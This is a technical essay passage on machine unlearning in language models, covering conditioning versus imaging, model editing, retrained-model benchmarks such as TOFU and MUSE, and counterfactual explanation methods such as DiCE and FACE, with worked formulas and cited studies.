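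Both senses can be put into numbers. The KL divergence of the new probabilities *q* from the old ones *p* is

$$\mathrm{KL}[q\,\|\,p]=\sum_i q_i\log\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

Conditioning multiplies the probability of every permitted answer by 1/0.40, or 2.5, so its divergence is ln 2.5, or 0.92 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Imaging changes the probability of only one permitted answer, "detective fiction", which becomes seven times as probable, so its divergence is 0.70 × ln 7, or 1.36 nats.

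No other way of removing "true crime" does better than 0.92. For any *q* that gives the unwanted answer no probability,

$$\mathrm{KL}[q\,\|\,p]=\mathrm{KL}[q\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid A)]+\log\frac{1}{P(A)}$$

The last term is fixed at 0.92. The term before it is the divergence from the conditioned probabilities, which is zero if *q* equals them and positive otherwise.

To measure how far probability moves, we need distances between the answers. Suppose "detective fiction" is one unit from "true crime", and "fantasy" and "romance" are each three units away. Both rules move 0.60 of probability. Imaging moves all of it one unit, for a total of 0.60. Conditioning moves 0.15 to "detective fiction" and 0.45 to the two distant genres, for a total of 1.50. No rule can have a lower total than imaging, because imaging moves each share of probability that has to move to the nearest permitted answer.

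Some training methods resemble conditioning or imaging, though only by analogy. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty behaves like conditioning, since its exact solution divides the lost probability among the remaining alternatives in proportion to their original probabilities. Gradient ascent matches neither rule, because it favours the most probable alternative more strongly than conditioning does. Training on a matched replacement is closer to imaging, since someone or something has first judged which alternative is similar.

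Conditioning and imaging treat rare answers differently. If the model's probability of saying "I don't know" were 0.0001, conditioning on the absence of "true crime" would raise it only to 0.00025. An answer that is very rare among the permitted ones stays very rare after conditioning. Imaging could make "I don't know" common, but only with a similarity measure that places it next to "true crime", which is hard to defend on grounds of meaning. A developer who wants the model to admit ignorance therefore needs a reason other than closeness, such as honesty towards users.

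Conditioning has a weakness when the unwanted answer is almost certain, as memorised answers often are. If "true crime" had a probability of 0.999, conditioning would multiply the probabilities of the other answers by a thousand, and the result would depend entirely on how the model had divided the remaining 0.001 among them. At a probability of exactly one, as Eva and Hartmann note, conditioning is undefined because there is nothing to rescale, but imaging still works.

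The quality of imaging's results depends on the similarity measure. If "fantasy" were ranked nearest, it would end at 0.85. Peter Gärdenfors extended the rule in 1982 to allow an excluded world's probability to be divided among several others. If all three genres were equally near and shared the 0.60 evenly, "fantasy" would have 0.45, "detective fiction" 0.30 and "romance" 0.25. This would make "romance", the least likely genre, five times as probable as before, based only on the judgement that the three are equally near.

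Training also seldom removes an output completely, so partial changes matter. Conditioning has a well-known extension to partial changes, and Eva and Hartmann examined the corresponding extension of imaging. They proved that, under extended imaging, someone who becomes slightly more confident in the premises of a simple valid argument can end up *less* confident in its conclusion, however ties are split. Extended conditioning never has this effect. This result counts against imaging as a general rule for learning from evidence, though perhaps less against using it to pick a replacement.

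### Learning that something is false, or supposing it were

The two rules apply to different questions, and Eva and colleagues explain the difference with a well-known pair of sentences about Kennedy's assassination. If Oswald *didn't* shoot Kennedy, someone else did, because Kennedy was certainly shot. If Oswald *hadn't* shot Kennedy, Kennedy would have left Dallas unharmed, because a world where Oswald missed is more like ours than a world with a second gunman.

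We use "if it didn't" to consider what to believe on learning that something is false, given everything else we know. The standard model of this is conditioning. "If it hadn't" is for considering how things would have gone, and the standard model of that is imaging.

Logicians draw a parallel distinction for beliefs that a person either holds or lacks. *Belief revision* takes in new information about a world that has stayed the same, and keeps the whole set of beliefs as similar as possible to the old one. *Belief update* records that the world has changed. It takes each world the person considered possible, finds the nearest worlds where the new information is true, and builds the new beliefs from those. Researchers had often remarked that conditioning is revision with probabilities and imaging is update with probabilities. Eva and colleagues tested this by counting a person as believing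 whatever has a probability above some threshold. They found conditions under which conditioning agrees with revision and others under which imaging agrees with update, but none under which conditioning agrees with update or imaging agrees with revision.

If a reader learns that the invented author doesn't write true crime after all, the sensible guess is the next most likely genre, "fantasy". If the reader asks what she would write if she gave up true crime, "detective fiction" is a better answer. An instruction to make a model stop saying "true crime" doesn't specify which of these two questions the developer wants the replacement to answer.

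### Changing a model's facts

*Model editing* changes a trained language model's answer about a particular fact, usually with a few steps of fine-tuning on one prompt and its new answer. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) treats it as a form of belief revision and draws on Lewis's work to discuss how to decide which world an edit should lead to.

If a reliable source reported that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, they might both be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. Hase and colleagues ask what probability an edited model should then give to Obama being American, and find no clear answer. Similarly, if the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, there would be little reason to prefer any one of the many other possible addresses. They argue that many statements of the form "it is not the case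 that X", where X was a true fact, leave many possible worlds open. Training that only suppresses an answer amounts to an instruction of that form, although they don't discuss gradient ascent here.

Because it is so uncertain what else should change after a real edit, they built an artificial world in which they could calculate the right changes. They took people, places and other subjects from Wikidata, a public database, and specified which facts depend on which. For example, a person's place of education affects their probable occupation. They generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences about this world and trained a small language model on them from scratch. The model memorised more than 90 per cent of 100,000 facts.

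Their standard of comparison was an ideal Bayesian reasoner, a statistical model that saw the same sentences and updates its beliefs by conditioning. It finds the probability of an occupation by averaging over the places where the person might have studied:

$$p(\text{occupation}\mid\text{person})=\sum_{\text{school}}p(\text{occupation}\mid\text{school})\;p(\text{school}\mid\text{person})$$

An edit counts as a batch of new observations, such as 1,000 sentences giving the new school. This raises the probability of that school, which in turn changes the probabilities of the occupations. Hase and colleagues then edited the language model by fine-tuning and compared its answers with the reasoner's over 5,000 test cases. The most revealing cases are those where the edit should also change the answer to a linked question about the same subject.

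| Question | Agreement before the edit | Agreement after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90% | 100% |
| A linked fact about the same subject | 97% | 1% |
| The same kind of fact about another subject | 91% | 90% |
| The linked kind of fact about another subject | 98% | 98% |

The model learned the new fact and barely changed on other subjects, but it almost never inferred what followed from the new fact. In one case the researchers changed where a woman had studied, which should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The edited model didn't make that change, and it also failed to accept a sentence stating that the new fact was true.

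The model had only 83 million parameters, and Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger one might do better. They tested a single editing method, and every edit supplied a definite new answer, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when training only suppresses an answer. They present the Obama and Trudeau problem as a judgement about which world is most similar, but the ideal reasoner they use as a standard updates by conditioning. A standard based on imaging could give different correct answers, although a change of school would probably still change a person's likely career.

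If larger models behave in the same way, training on even a well-chosen replacement will not by itself change what a model says about related facts. A model trained to say that the invented author writes detective fiction might still describe the murder trials she attended for her research.

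## What would a model that never saw the data say?

When someone asks a developer to delete certain data, the standard answer is that the model should say whatever a model retrained without that data would say. This is a counterfactual like those in the previous section, and it supposes that the forget set was never in the training data. The training procedure determines what follows from that supposition, much as the equations do in a causal model, so nobody has to judge which possible world is closest.

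The retrained model would have to base its answer about the invented author's genre on the question and on what it learned about other authors. It might usually output "fantasy" and occasionally, by luck, "true crime". In practice, the retrained model serves mainly as a standard for judging methods that need less compute.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

Training involves chance, for example in the starting parameters, so the same data can produce different models. The definitions therefore compare probability distributions over models. Write *D* for the training data, *F* for the forget set and *R* for the retain set. Yoon and colleagues define exact unlearning as

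$$\mathcal{L}\big(\mathrm{Unlearn}(\Theta_D,F)\big)=\mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)$$

where Θ with a subscript is a model trained on that data and the script L is its distribution. The equality must hold for every training set and every forget set. Large models can rarely meet this, so most researchers aim for approximate unlearning:

$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\mathrm{Unlearn}(\Theta_D,F)),\,\mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big)\le\tau$$

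The definition leaves open both the distance and the tolerance τ. One common choice comes from differential privacy, a mathematical standard for how little a result may reveal about any one person's data. It requires, for every set *O* of possible models,

$$\Pr[\Theta'\in O]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[\Theta_R\in O]+\delta$$

where Θ′ is the unlearned model, and the same inequality with the two models swapped. If ε and δ are small, someone who inspects the model can hardly tell whether the developer unlearned or retrained it. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, point out that checking this directly would mean comparing distributions over millions or billions of parameters, so researchers usually compare outputs.

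### Why the distance matters

Different distance measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. Even matching parameters, which seems the most thorough test, can't prove that the forget set had no influence on a model. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows that two datasets with no examples in common can lead to the same parameters.

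Another weakness of comparing outputs is that two models can match closely and still differ in how fast they relearn a removed ability. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained one small language model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's probabilities on text in both languages, until the difference was close to zero. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the originally bilingual one learned it much faster. A third model, trained from random starting parameters to produce the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

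Even a comparison of outputs depends on which outputs the tester picks. TOFU's standard test, called forget quality, compares how the unlearned and retrained models rate paraphrases of the correct answers against wrong ones, and its best score is zero. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to train a model to forget 1 per cent of TOFU's fictional authors. The score improved from −20.73 to −5.03, although the model still recited original answers word for word. With the original wording in place of the paraphrases, the score was −31.05.

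Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, found that testing only the phrasings used in training can also mislead. They taught small models made-up facts, tried many ways of removing them, and compared the results with models retrained without those facts. Models that came close to the retrained models on familiar phrasings still showed knowledge of the facts on new phrasings, where their average loss was 2.8 nats below the level for facts never learned.

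They also repeated the retraining on the same data to measure how much the loss on individual facts varies. In a typical model family, one fact in ten shifted by 0.93 nats or more, so a much stricter tolerance would fail even a second retrained model.

### Why a refusal can pass the test

Yoon and colleagues would keep the name "unlearning" for attempts to match the retrained model, and they sort other work by its aim. Suppression, which includes gradient ascent and NPO, makes chosen outputs less probable. Obfuscation, which includes RMU, scrambles the model's internal activity. Editing overwrites one answer with another, and refusal training teaches the model to decline. They consider all of these useful, but think each needs its own name and test.

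Ren and colleagues classify gradient ascent and NPO as attempts at removal, because these methods aim to reverse the original training, and they classify refusals and wrong labels as suppression. Their categories depend on what a method's designers intend, whereas Yoon and colleagues ask what the method guarantees. Yoon and colleagues' stricter standard fits the evidence better, since researchers recovered private details from gradient ascent and NPO models merely by storing the parameters less precisely.

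Many tests count any failure to reproduce the original answer as forgetting. ROUGE, a common measure, counts the words and word sequences that two texts share. "I don't know" shares almost nothing with a factual answer, so a model that always refuses scores near zero, which looks like perfect forgetting. A model retrained without the data can score higher, because it may guess partly right or produce a sentence of the same form.

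Cho and colleagues asked three models, retrained without a tenth of TOFU's authors, about the profession of one omitted author's father. The table shows the probabilities of some of the models' guesses, converted from log-probabilities.

| Answer | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a professional videographer" | 30% | 6% | 0.2% |
| "a respected dermatologist in Taipei" | 15% | 41% | 18% |
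| "a professional photographer" | 2% | 1% | 3% |

The models favour many of the same guesses, but with different levels of confidence. None had any information about the father. They had all recently trained on confident answers about other authors, which is probably why they guess in the same style. A model unlearned with DPO sometimes replied that its understanding didn't cover the subject. A retrained model assigned that reply a probability below 10⁻³¹.

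Cho and colleagues compare whole distributions by sampling answers from the unlearned and retrained models and adding the KL divergences in both directions. On TOFU, a second retrained model was closer to the first than a model produced by any of the five unlearning methods they tried. Gradient ascent moved the model further from the retrained one as training went on.

They found the same in image models. When asked for Van Gogh's style, models retrained without it painted in a consistent but wrong style, with browns, blues and wavy backgrounds. Models that had the style erased produced pictures with no particular style, from which an observer could infer that something had been removed. The distance between two retrained models was 1.9. The original model, which could still imitate Van Gogh, was 108 from a retrained one. Two erasure methods increased this distance to 209 and 328, although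 an image classifier rated them 100 and 98 per cent successful.

In these figures, KL divergence ranks a model that still imitates Van Gogh as closer to the standard than one that doesn't, because it grows without limit when one model assigns very low probability to the other's outputs. A developer with a duty to remove the style could hardly accept that ranking.

### Can training reach the retrained model?

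Gradient ascent should stop when the loss on each forgotten example reaches the level it would have in a model retrained without that example. Nobody knows those levels, and they differ between examples, which Georgiev and colleagues call the missing targets problem. *MUSE* (2024), a benchmark for unlearning, treats stopping too early and stopping too late as privacy failures, since an abnormally low or high loss can reveal that a text was in the training data.

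Georgiev and colleagues first tested the case where the targets are known, by training image classifiers to reproduce a retrained model's outputs on the forget set and a sample of the retain set. The classifiers closely matched the retrained model on other images too, and training them took less than 5 per cent of the compute needed for retraining. To manage without a retrained model, the researchers predicted its outputs by adding up the estimated effect of each training example. This worked nearly as well, but they had to train thousands of models on random subsets of the data beforehand. An estimate that needed much less compute was less accurate.

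Most methods for unlearning in language models use far less information. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025), Yu, He and colleagues call a method *local* if it uses only gradients computed on the forget set, as the plain forms of gradient ascent and NPO do. They prove that local gradient ascent cannot reliably reach the retrained model when training happened in stages.

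The proof concerns linear regression with more parameters than examples. One model trains on dataset A and then on B, and another on B and then on A, each time with a penalty for moving far from its previous parameters. Both then go through the same gradient ascent on a forget set of *k* examples, whose inputs form the matrix *X*. When one update is subtracted from the other, the answers in the forget set cancel out. The difference between the two models' parameters after *t* steps of size η is

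$$\Delta\theta_t=\Big(I+\frac{2\eta}{k}X^{\top}X\Big)^{t}\,\Delta\theta_0$$

Each step magnifies the difference between the two models in the directions that the forget set's inputs span and leaves it unchanged in all others. Yu and colleagues prove that the models almost surely differ in the magnified directions from the start, so their predictions move apart exponentially. After enough steps, they can't both be within a fixed distance of the same retrained model.

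One objection is that each order of training should have its own retrained model as the target. Gradient ascent would still fail in the long run, because the two targets stay a fixed distance apart while the unlearned models keep diverging. But this long-run failure is not very informative, because gradient ascent on a squared error eventually moves even a single model away from any fixed target. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that use the retain set or that prepare for deletion during the original training.

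Experiments on real language models show that training order also matters early on. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on instructions, TOFU, mathematics and refusals of unsafe requests. They varied when the refusals came, then made every model unlearn them. Models that had seen the same data diverged within a few steps, and in some cases the effect on mathematical accuracy differed between orders by more than 20 percentage points. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, the model forgot the refusals most slowly when it had learned them last.

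A smaller experiment tested whether suppressing one wording also suppresses another. Yu and colleagues wrote 40 unsafe prompts and gave each one two differently worded compliant openings and one refusal. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the three kinds of answer in each of the six possible orders. Then they applied gradient ascent to one of the compliant wordings and tracked the probabilities of all three answers.

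The other compliant wording became less likely than the refusal in only two of the six orders, those where the model had learned the suppressed wording first. In the other four, only the suppressed wording became less likely, and the model was still likely to comply in different words. The same training can therefore leave either a refusal or a rephrasing as the likelier answer, depending on the order in which the model learned the answers, which the developer may not know. The experiment covers only one model and three fixed answers per prompt, so the result may not hold more widely.

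This comparison also shows that the goals of data deletion and safety can conflict. A model retrained without the suppressed wording would still have learned the other compliant wording, and would presumably still use it. The four orders that left that wording intact may therefore be closer to correct for data deletion. A safety team would prefer the two orders in which both wordings became unlikely.

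### Where the standard gives no answer, or a bad one

The retrained model is a clear standard when someone can list the data to remove. But a chatbot's habit of flattering its users, or its ability to explain how weapons work, may come from more texts than anyone could list. *The Erasure Illusion* (2025) notes that a forget set often only partly represents the ability to be removed, because similar information may exist elsewhere in the training data. A developer could remove a hundred documents, a million, or every text that mentions chemistry. Each choice would produce a different retrained model, and the standard gives no basis for choosing which one to imitate.

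Even with a complete list, the retrained model may repeat the unwanted fact if the retain set also contains it. Yoon and colleagues accept this because the model then learned the fact from data it was allowed to use, but that does little to help someone who wants their home address kept secret.

The retrained model may also be confidently wrong, which matters when the subject is a real person. *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that evaluations based on the retrained model accept false answers, because that model might give them too. Yoon and colleagues reply that unlearning is meant to remove the influence of data, not to make a model truthful. The reply is consistent, but a developer who cares about truth then needs a further criterion, such as the one in *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026), which requires models to acknowledge what they no longer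 know.

### Substitutes for the retrained model

If the forget set came late in training, a copy of the model saved before then can show how a model that never saw the data would answer. Yang and Yeung trained models to match such a copy on the forget set and the current model on everything else. On TOFU, the resulting models were at a distance of about 0.1 from the retrained model, compared with 0.7 to 1.2 for gradient ascent and NPO. In their experiments with made-up facts, however, the method tended to suppress only the phrasings used in training. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026) avoids the need for an earlier copy by training the model to treat forget-set examples the way the starting model treats examples held out from training.

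Yao (2026), in *H2DF*, gives each forgotten example a target range for its loss, which a developer estimates beforehand from comparable texts outside the training data. If *s* is the example's current loss and the range runs from *a* to *b*, training minimises

$$h(a-s)+\gamma\,h(s-b)$$

*h* is a smooth function that is close to zero for negative inputs and rises steadily for positive ones. When the loss is below the range, the first term pushes it up, as gradient ascent does. When the loss is above the range, the second term pulls it back down, with a strength set by γ. Inside the range, both terms have little effect.

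On TOFU, Yao used only the lower limit and added some training on the retain set. The results were almost the same as for gradient ascent with a retain loss, although the new method used retain data only at every tenth step. Yao did not compare the results with those of a retrained model. On news articles from MUSE, with both limits, only 13 per cent of forgotten examples ended inside their range, compared with 14 per cent for SimNPO, a variant of NPO with no target range. The upper limit reduced overshooting, but in a repeat run with a different random seed, 93 per cent of the examples checked were still below their range when training stopped.

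The range also depends on the comparison texts. Yang and Yeung found that TOFU's retrained model had a loss of 0.5 to 2 on the forgotten answers, because it learns what such answers look like from the data on the remaining authors. Facts that no model had learned had a loss of about 8. A range estimated from such facts would require far more forgetting than retraining produces.

Yao presents the method as a way to control the strength of forgetting and states that it doesn't certify removal. It is useful for limiting gradient ascent, but unlike the retrained model, it doesn't provide a replacement answer. The target loss specifies only how improbable the old answer should become, and a model can reach it by guessing, refusing or writing gibberish.

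## How do counterfactual explanation methods find the nearest alternative?

When there is no retrained model to imitate, a developer who wants a close replacement needs another way to define "close". Philosophers could leave the similarity measure open, but software that finds the nearest alternative needs a formula for it. Much of the work on such formulas concerns *counterfactual explanations*, which are small changes to an input that would have changed a model's decision. For example, a bank might tell a rejected applicant that it would have approved the loan if they had earned £45,000 instead of £30,000.

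In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed counterfactual explanations for people affected by automated decisions, because such explanations don't require anyone to understand the model's inner workings. They borrowed the idea of the closest possible world from philosophy and offered a default distance measure, which they expected others to adapt to each task.

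### Searching for the nearest input

Their method looks for the input *x*′ that solves

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\big(f_w(x')-y'\big)^2+d(x,x')$$

Here *x* is the original input, *x*′ is the new input, *f* is the model, *w* stands for its parameters, *y*′ is the output the person wants, and *d* is a distance. The first term is small when the model's output for *x*′ is close to *y*′, and the second is small when *x*′ is close to *x*. The software starts from a random *x*′ and adjusts it in small steps, much as training adjusts parameters. It raises λ, the weight on the first term, until the output is close enough to *y*′. Because a search can get stuck at a poor solution, the software runs it from several starting points and keeps the best result.

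The default distance is

$$d(x,x')=\sum_{k}\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

where *k* runs over the input's features, such as salary or age. MAD is the median absolute deviation, which measures how far a typical person's value lies from the median. Dividing by it makes a change count for less in a feature that varies widely, and a few extreme values hardly affect it. Adding up absolute differences also tends to produce answers that change only a few features, which are easier to explain.

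In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) give the example of a lender that approves anyone whose salary plus five times their bank balance reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 has a total of $200,000. They could qualify with $25,000 more in salary, $5,000 more in the bank, or a combination of the two.

Measured in dollars, the larger balance is the nearer alternative. Dividing each change by the median absolute deviation for that feature among the lender's customers can reverse the order. If the deviation is $20,000 for salaries and $2,000 for balances, the rise in salary has a distance of 25,000/20,000, or 1.25, and the rise in balance has a distance of 5,000/2,000, or 2.5, so the higher salary is nearer. The table includes three other common measures.

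| Measure | Salary in the nearest approved case | Balance in the nearest approved case | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute distance in dollars | $75,000 | $30,000 | 5,000 |
| Absolute distance weighted by MAD | $100,000 | $25,000 | 1.25 |
| Euclidean distance with the same weights | $95,000 | $26,000 | 1.12 |
| Mahalanobis distance | $92,500 | $26,500 | 0.91 |
| Number of features changed | Any sufficient change to one feature | Any sufficient change to one feature | 1 |

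Euclidean distance squares each difference before adding, so it favours several moderate changes over one large one. Mahalanobis distance also accounts for correlations. The row above treats $20,000 and $2,000 as standard deviations and assumes a correlation of 0.625 between salary and balance. With that correlation, people with higher salaries usually have higher balances, so a case where both rise together counts as nearer. Counting the changed features ignores the size of each change, so a salary of $100,000 and one of $500,000 are equally close.

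Wachter and colleagues found differences just as large with real data. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade-point average and entrance exam score. For each student, they then searched for the nearest case with an average prediction. The table shows one student whose prediction was above average.

| Case | Grade-point average | Exam score |
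|---|---|---|
| The student | 3.7 | 48.0 |
| Nearest by squared Euclidean distance, unscaled | −1.6 | 45.9 |
| Nearest by squared Euclidean distance, scaled by standard deviation | 3.5 | 33.1 |
| Nearest by absolute distance weighted by MAD | 3.7 | 32.4 |

The unscaled search returned a negative grade-point average, which no student has. It counted a five-point drop as a minor change because it did not adjust for grade-point averages covering a much narrower range than exam scores.

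### Using the data as a guide

All these distances can rank a point as near even if no real person resembles it. One remedy is to measure distance in a learned representation. A neural network called an autoencoder compresses each input into a short list of numbers and learns to rebuild the input from it. Searching among those lists tends to produce results that look like real cases. *FCx* (Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos, 2026) uses a network of this kind and adds constraints on which changes are feasible. Specialists supply some of the constraints, and software infers others from the data. However, the units of a learned distance mean nothing to the applicant, and it is hard to explain why one case ranks as nearer than another.

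Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019), in *FACE*, measure the length of a route through real cases instead. Their software links each training example to others within a set distance, and gives the link between examples *i* and *j* a cost:

$$w_{ij}=-\log \hat p\!\left(\frac{x_i+x_j}{2}\right)\,\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert$$

The last factor is the distance between the two examples, and *p̂* is the estimated density of data halfway between them, on a scale from zero to one. A link of length one has a weight of 0.69 where the density is 0.5 and 4.61 where it is 0.01, so a route through a well-populated region can be more than six times as long and still have about the same total weight. A standard shortest-path algorithm then finds the route with the lowest total weight to an example that has the desired decision and lies in a dense enough region. The user can delete links that represent impossible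 changes, such as becoming younger.

The method from Poyiadzi and colleagues always returns a real case, and each step towards it resembles other real cases. The approved person nearest to an applicant in a straight line may be in a position that nobody reaches from the applicant's, while someone further away may be reachable through a series of ordinary changes. The published evidence is thin, though. Poyiadzi and colleagues tested the method on an artificial dataset and on two images of a handwritten zero, which it turned into an eight by way of other zeros.

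### Why DiCE returns several answers

Even a realistic nearest case may be useless to a particular person, and a lender seldom knows which changes an applicant can make. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, therefore built a method called DiCE, which searches for *k* alternatives *c* at once by minimising

$$\frac1k\sum_{i}\mathrm{yloss}\big(f(c_i),y\big)+\frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_i d(c_i,x)-\lambda_2\det K,\qquad K_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+d(c_i,c_j)}$$

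The first term rewards alternatives that get the wanted decision, *y*, but gives no further reward once an alternative is safely past the decision threshold. A squared error would keep rewarding movement towards complete certainty and so cause larger changes than necessary. The second term keeps the alternatives close to the original. The last term, the determinant of the matrix *K*, rewards differences among them. With two alternatives it equals 1 − 1/(1 + *d*)², where *d* is the distance between them. This is zero if they are identical, 0.75 if they are one unit apart, and approaches one as they separate further.

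On four datasets, nearly all of DiCE's alternatives were distinct and led to the desired decision, even when Mothilal and colleagues asked for ten. Methods without the diversity term often returned duplicates, but their alternatives were closer to the original input.

In one test, a model predicted that an unmarried 22-year-old woman with a high-school education would earn less than $50,000. One of DiCE's alternatives was a self-employed 34-year-old with a doctorate. Another had a professional degree, worked 57 hours a week and was married. Mothilal and colleagues suspect that marriage appears because married people in the data earn more, rather than because getting married raises pay.

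### When the nearest alternative misleads

The nearest alternative often lies where training data is sparse, and models are usually least reliable there. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, call a counterfactual *justified* if it is connected to a correctly classified training example by a continuous path along which the model's decision stays the same. An unjustified counterfactual has no such path, so it probably reflects a quirk of the model.

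Laugel and colleagues sampled many points around each test case and checked which were justified. Depending on the dataset and model, between 29 and 81 per cent of cases had at least one unjustified counterfactual nearby. The danger also depends on what proportion of the nearby counterfactuals are unjustified, which varied widely. For measurements of iris flowers, 41 per cent of cases had at least one unjustified counterfactual nearby, but these made up only 0.05 per cent of the nearby counterfactuals. For data on criminal reoffending, they made up 27 per cent.

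The team then ran three existing search methods on cases where more than a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. On the reoffending data, 94 to 98 per cent of the counterfactuals the methods found were still justified. The lowest figure, 63 per cent, came from the iris data, but so few cases can have qualified there that it means little. The methods that accepted more distant counterfactuals did slightly better, so it may be better to accept a somewhat more distant counterfactual if real data support it.

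In images, the same search often produces *adversarial examples*, inputs with barely noticeable changes that make a model give the wrong label. In one well-known case, a classifier labelled a turtle as a rifle. Wachter and colleagues described such an input as "a counterfactual by a different name". *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) identifies conditions under which popular counterfactual and adversarial methods are equivalent, and derives limits on how far apart their solutions can be.

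Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally the same and differ only in what their features mean. For example, a person can learn something from a change in salary but not from a change in a thousand pixels. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, replies that researchers have also made adversarial examples from tables of meaningful features and useful explanations from images. He argues that an adversarial example must be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual may be classified correctly. A perfect classifier would therefore have counterfactuals, since some other input always gets a different label, but no adversarial examples. A counterfactual must also be as close as possible to the original input, while an adversarial example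 can be further away.

Freiesleben's account also explains why counterfactual searches on images go wrong so often. Possible images vastly outnumber training images, and training images with different labels lie far apart. The nearest input with a different label is therefore likely to be one that the model was not trained on and labels unreliably. He considers it an open question whether a better distance measure would prevent this.

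Another failure arises because features affect one another. In the loan example, Karimi and colleagues suppose that people save 30 per cent of their salary. A $10,000 salary rise then adds $3,000 to the applicant's balance, and the total reaches $225,000. The search that treated the features as independent had returned a salary rise of $25,000. Ignoring causes can also produce advice that doesn't work. A rice grower who moves a paddy uphill to get a better predicted yield also makes it colder, which may cancel the benefit. Karimi and colleagues prove that changing the recommended features generally leads to the recommended case only if those features affect none of the others. They propose searching for the action that takes the least effort, using a causal model to work out its effects on other features. Wachter and colleagues had left causes out deliberately, since accurate causal models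 are hard to build and people can use a counterfactual to check their records for errors without a causal model.

### Who sets the scale?

Dividing by the median absolute deviation makes the exchange rate between features depend on who else is in the data, as Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*. A year in a job might be equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in another's. In the loan example, a second lender with the same approval rule might have customers whose balances have a median absolute deviation of $10,000. Saving $5,000 would then have a distance of only 0.5, and the advice to the same applicant would switch from earning more to saving more.

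Barocas and colleagues would prefer a scale based on how hard each change is for the person, but this differs between people and lenders rarely know it. They also warn that a search for the easiest change can hide the main reason for a decision. For example, an explanation that mentions only income would hide the role of race if race had counted heavily against the applicant.

Recent studies give reason to doubt that any fixed formula matches what people want. In a pilot study, *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) compared options that minimised ordinary distance with options that minimised a distance weighted the same way for everyone. Participants chose the weighted option only 36 per cent of the time.

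In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) asked 167 people to rate 85 explanations of predictions about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. They compared the ratings with seven standard measures, including distance and the number of features changed. Six of the seven had almost no correlation with overall ratings across all the explanations. The seventh, which measures how much closer the new case is to examples of its predicted class than to examples of any other, had a correlation of 0.31. The direction of the correlations also depended on the topic. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer, smaller changes for mushrooms and fuller explanations for obesity. With at most 30 explanations per topic, the study could reliably detect only strong relationships, so it may have missed weaker ones.

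*Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that common benchmarks score every method with a few generic distances, so a method that uses a similarity measure designed for its data will tend to score badly.

### Counterfactuals for text

A common measure for text is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) divides this number by the length of the longer text and subtracts the result from one, so identical texts score one. The table applies the formula, counting in words, to the answer "She writes true crime".

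| New answer | Edits | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| "She never writes true crime" | 1 | 0.80 |
| "She writes detective fiction" | 2 | 0.50 |
| "She writes fantasy" | 2 | 0.50 |
| "Her genre is true crime" | 3 | 0.40 |

The measure scores the denial as most similar and the only answer that repeats the unwanted fact as least similar. It also can't distinguish detective fiction from fantasy. The same study therefore checks whether the edits fall on words that human annotators marked as relevant. *Why Are You Wrong?* (2025), which explains mistakes in matching descriptions to three-dimensional objects, also compares embeddings, which are vectors that represent the meaning of a text. Its search already maximises the similarity of embeddings, so it uses a separate language model as a judge to avoid evaluating the search with the measure it optimised.

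Language models can also write counterfactuals. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to change a description so that their own prediction would flip. The descriptions had only two to four features, so the researchers could collect a prediction for every combination and work out the nearest valid answer. OpenAI's o3 always flipped its prediction, but on heart disease it overshot the nearest answer by half the span of the dataset on average. When the researchers asked for the smallest possible change, o3 flipped its prediction only about 40 per cent of the time. No model found a nearest answer in more than 32 per cent of cases on any dataset. The researchers repeated one experiment with four distance measures, including one based on embeddings, and each time found the same trade-off between flipping the prediction and keeping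 the change small.

These models are old, and newer ones may do better. The task is also harder than writing replacements for AltPO because the model has to predict its own decisions. Still, a developer who asks a model for a "similar" replacement would be wise to measure how similar it is.

### Changing the input or changing the model

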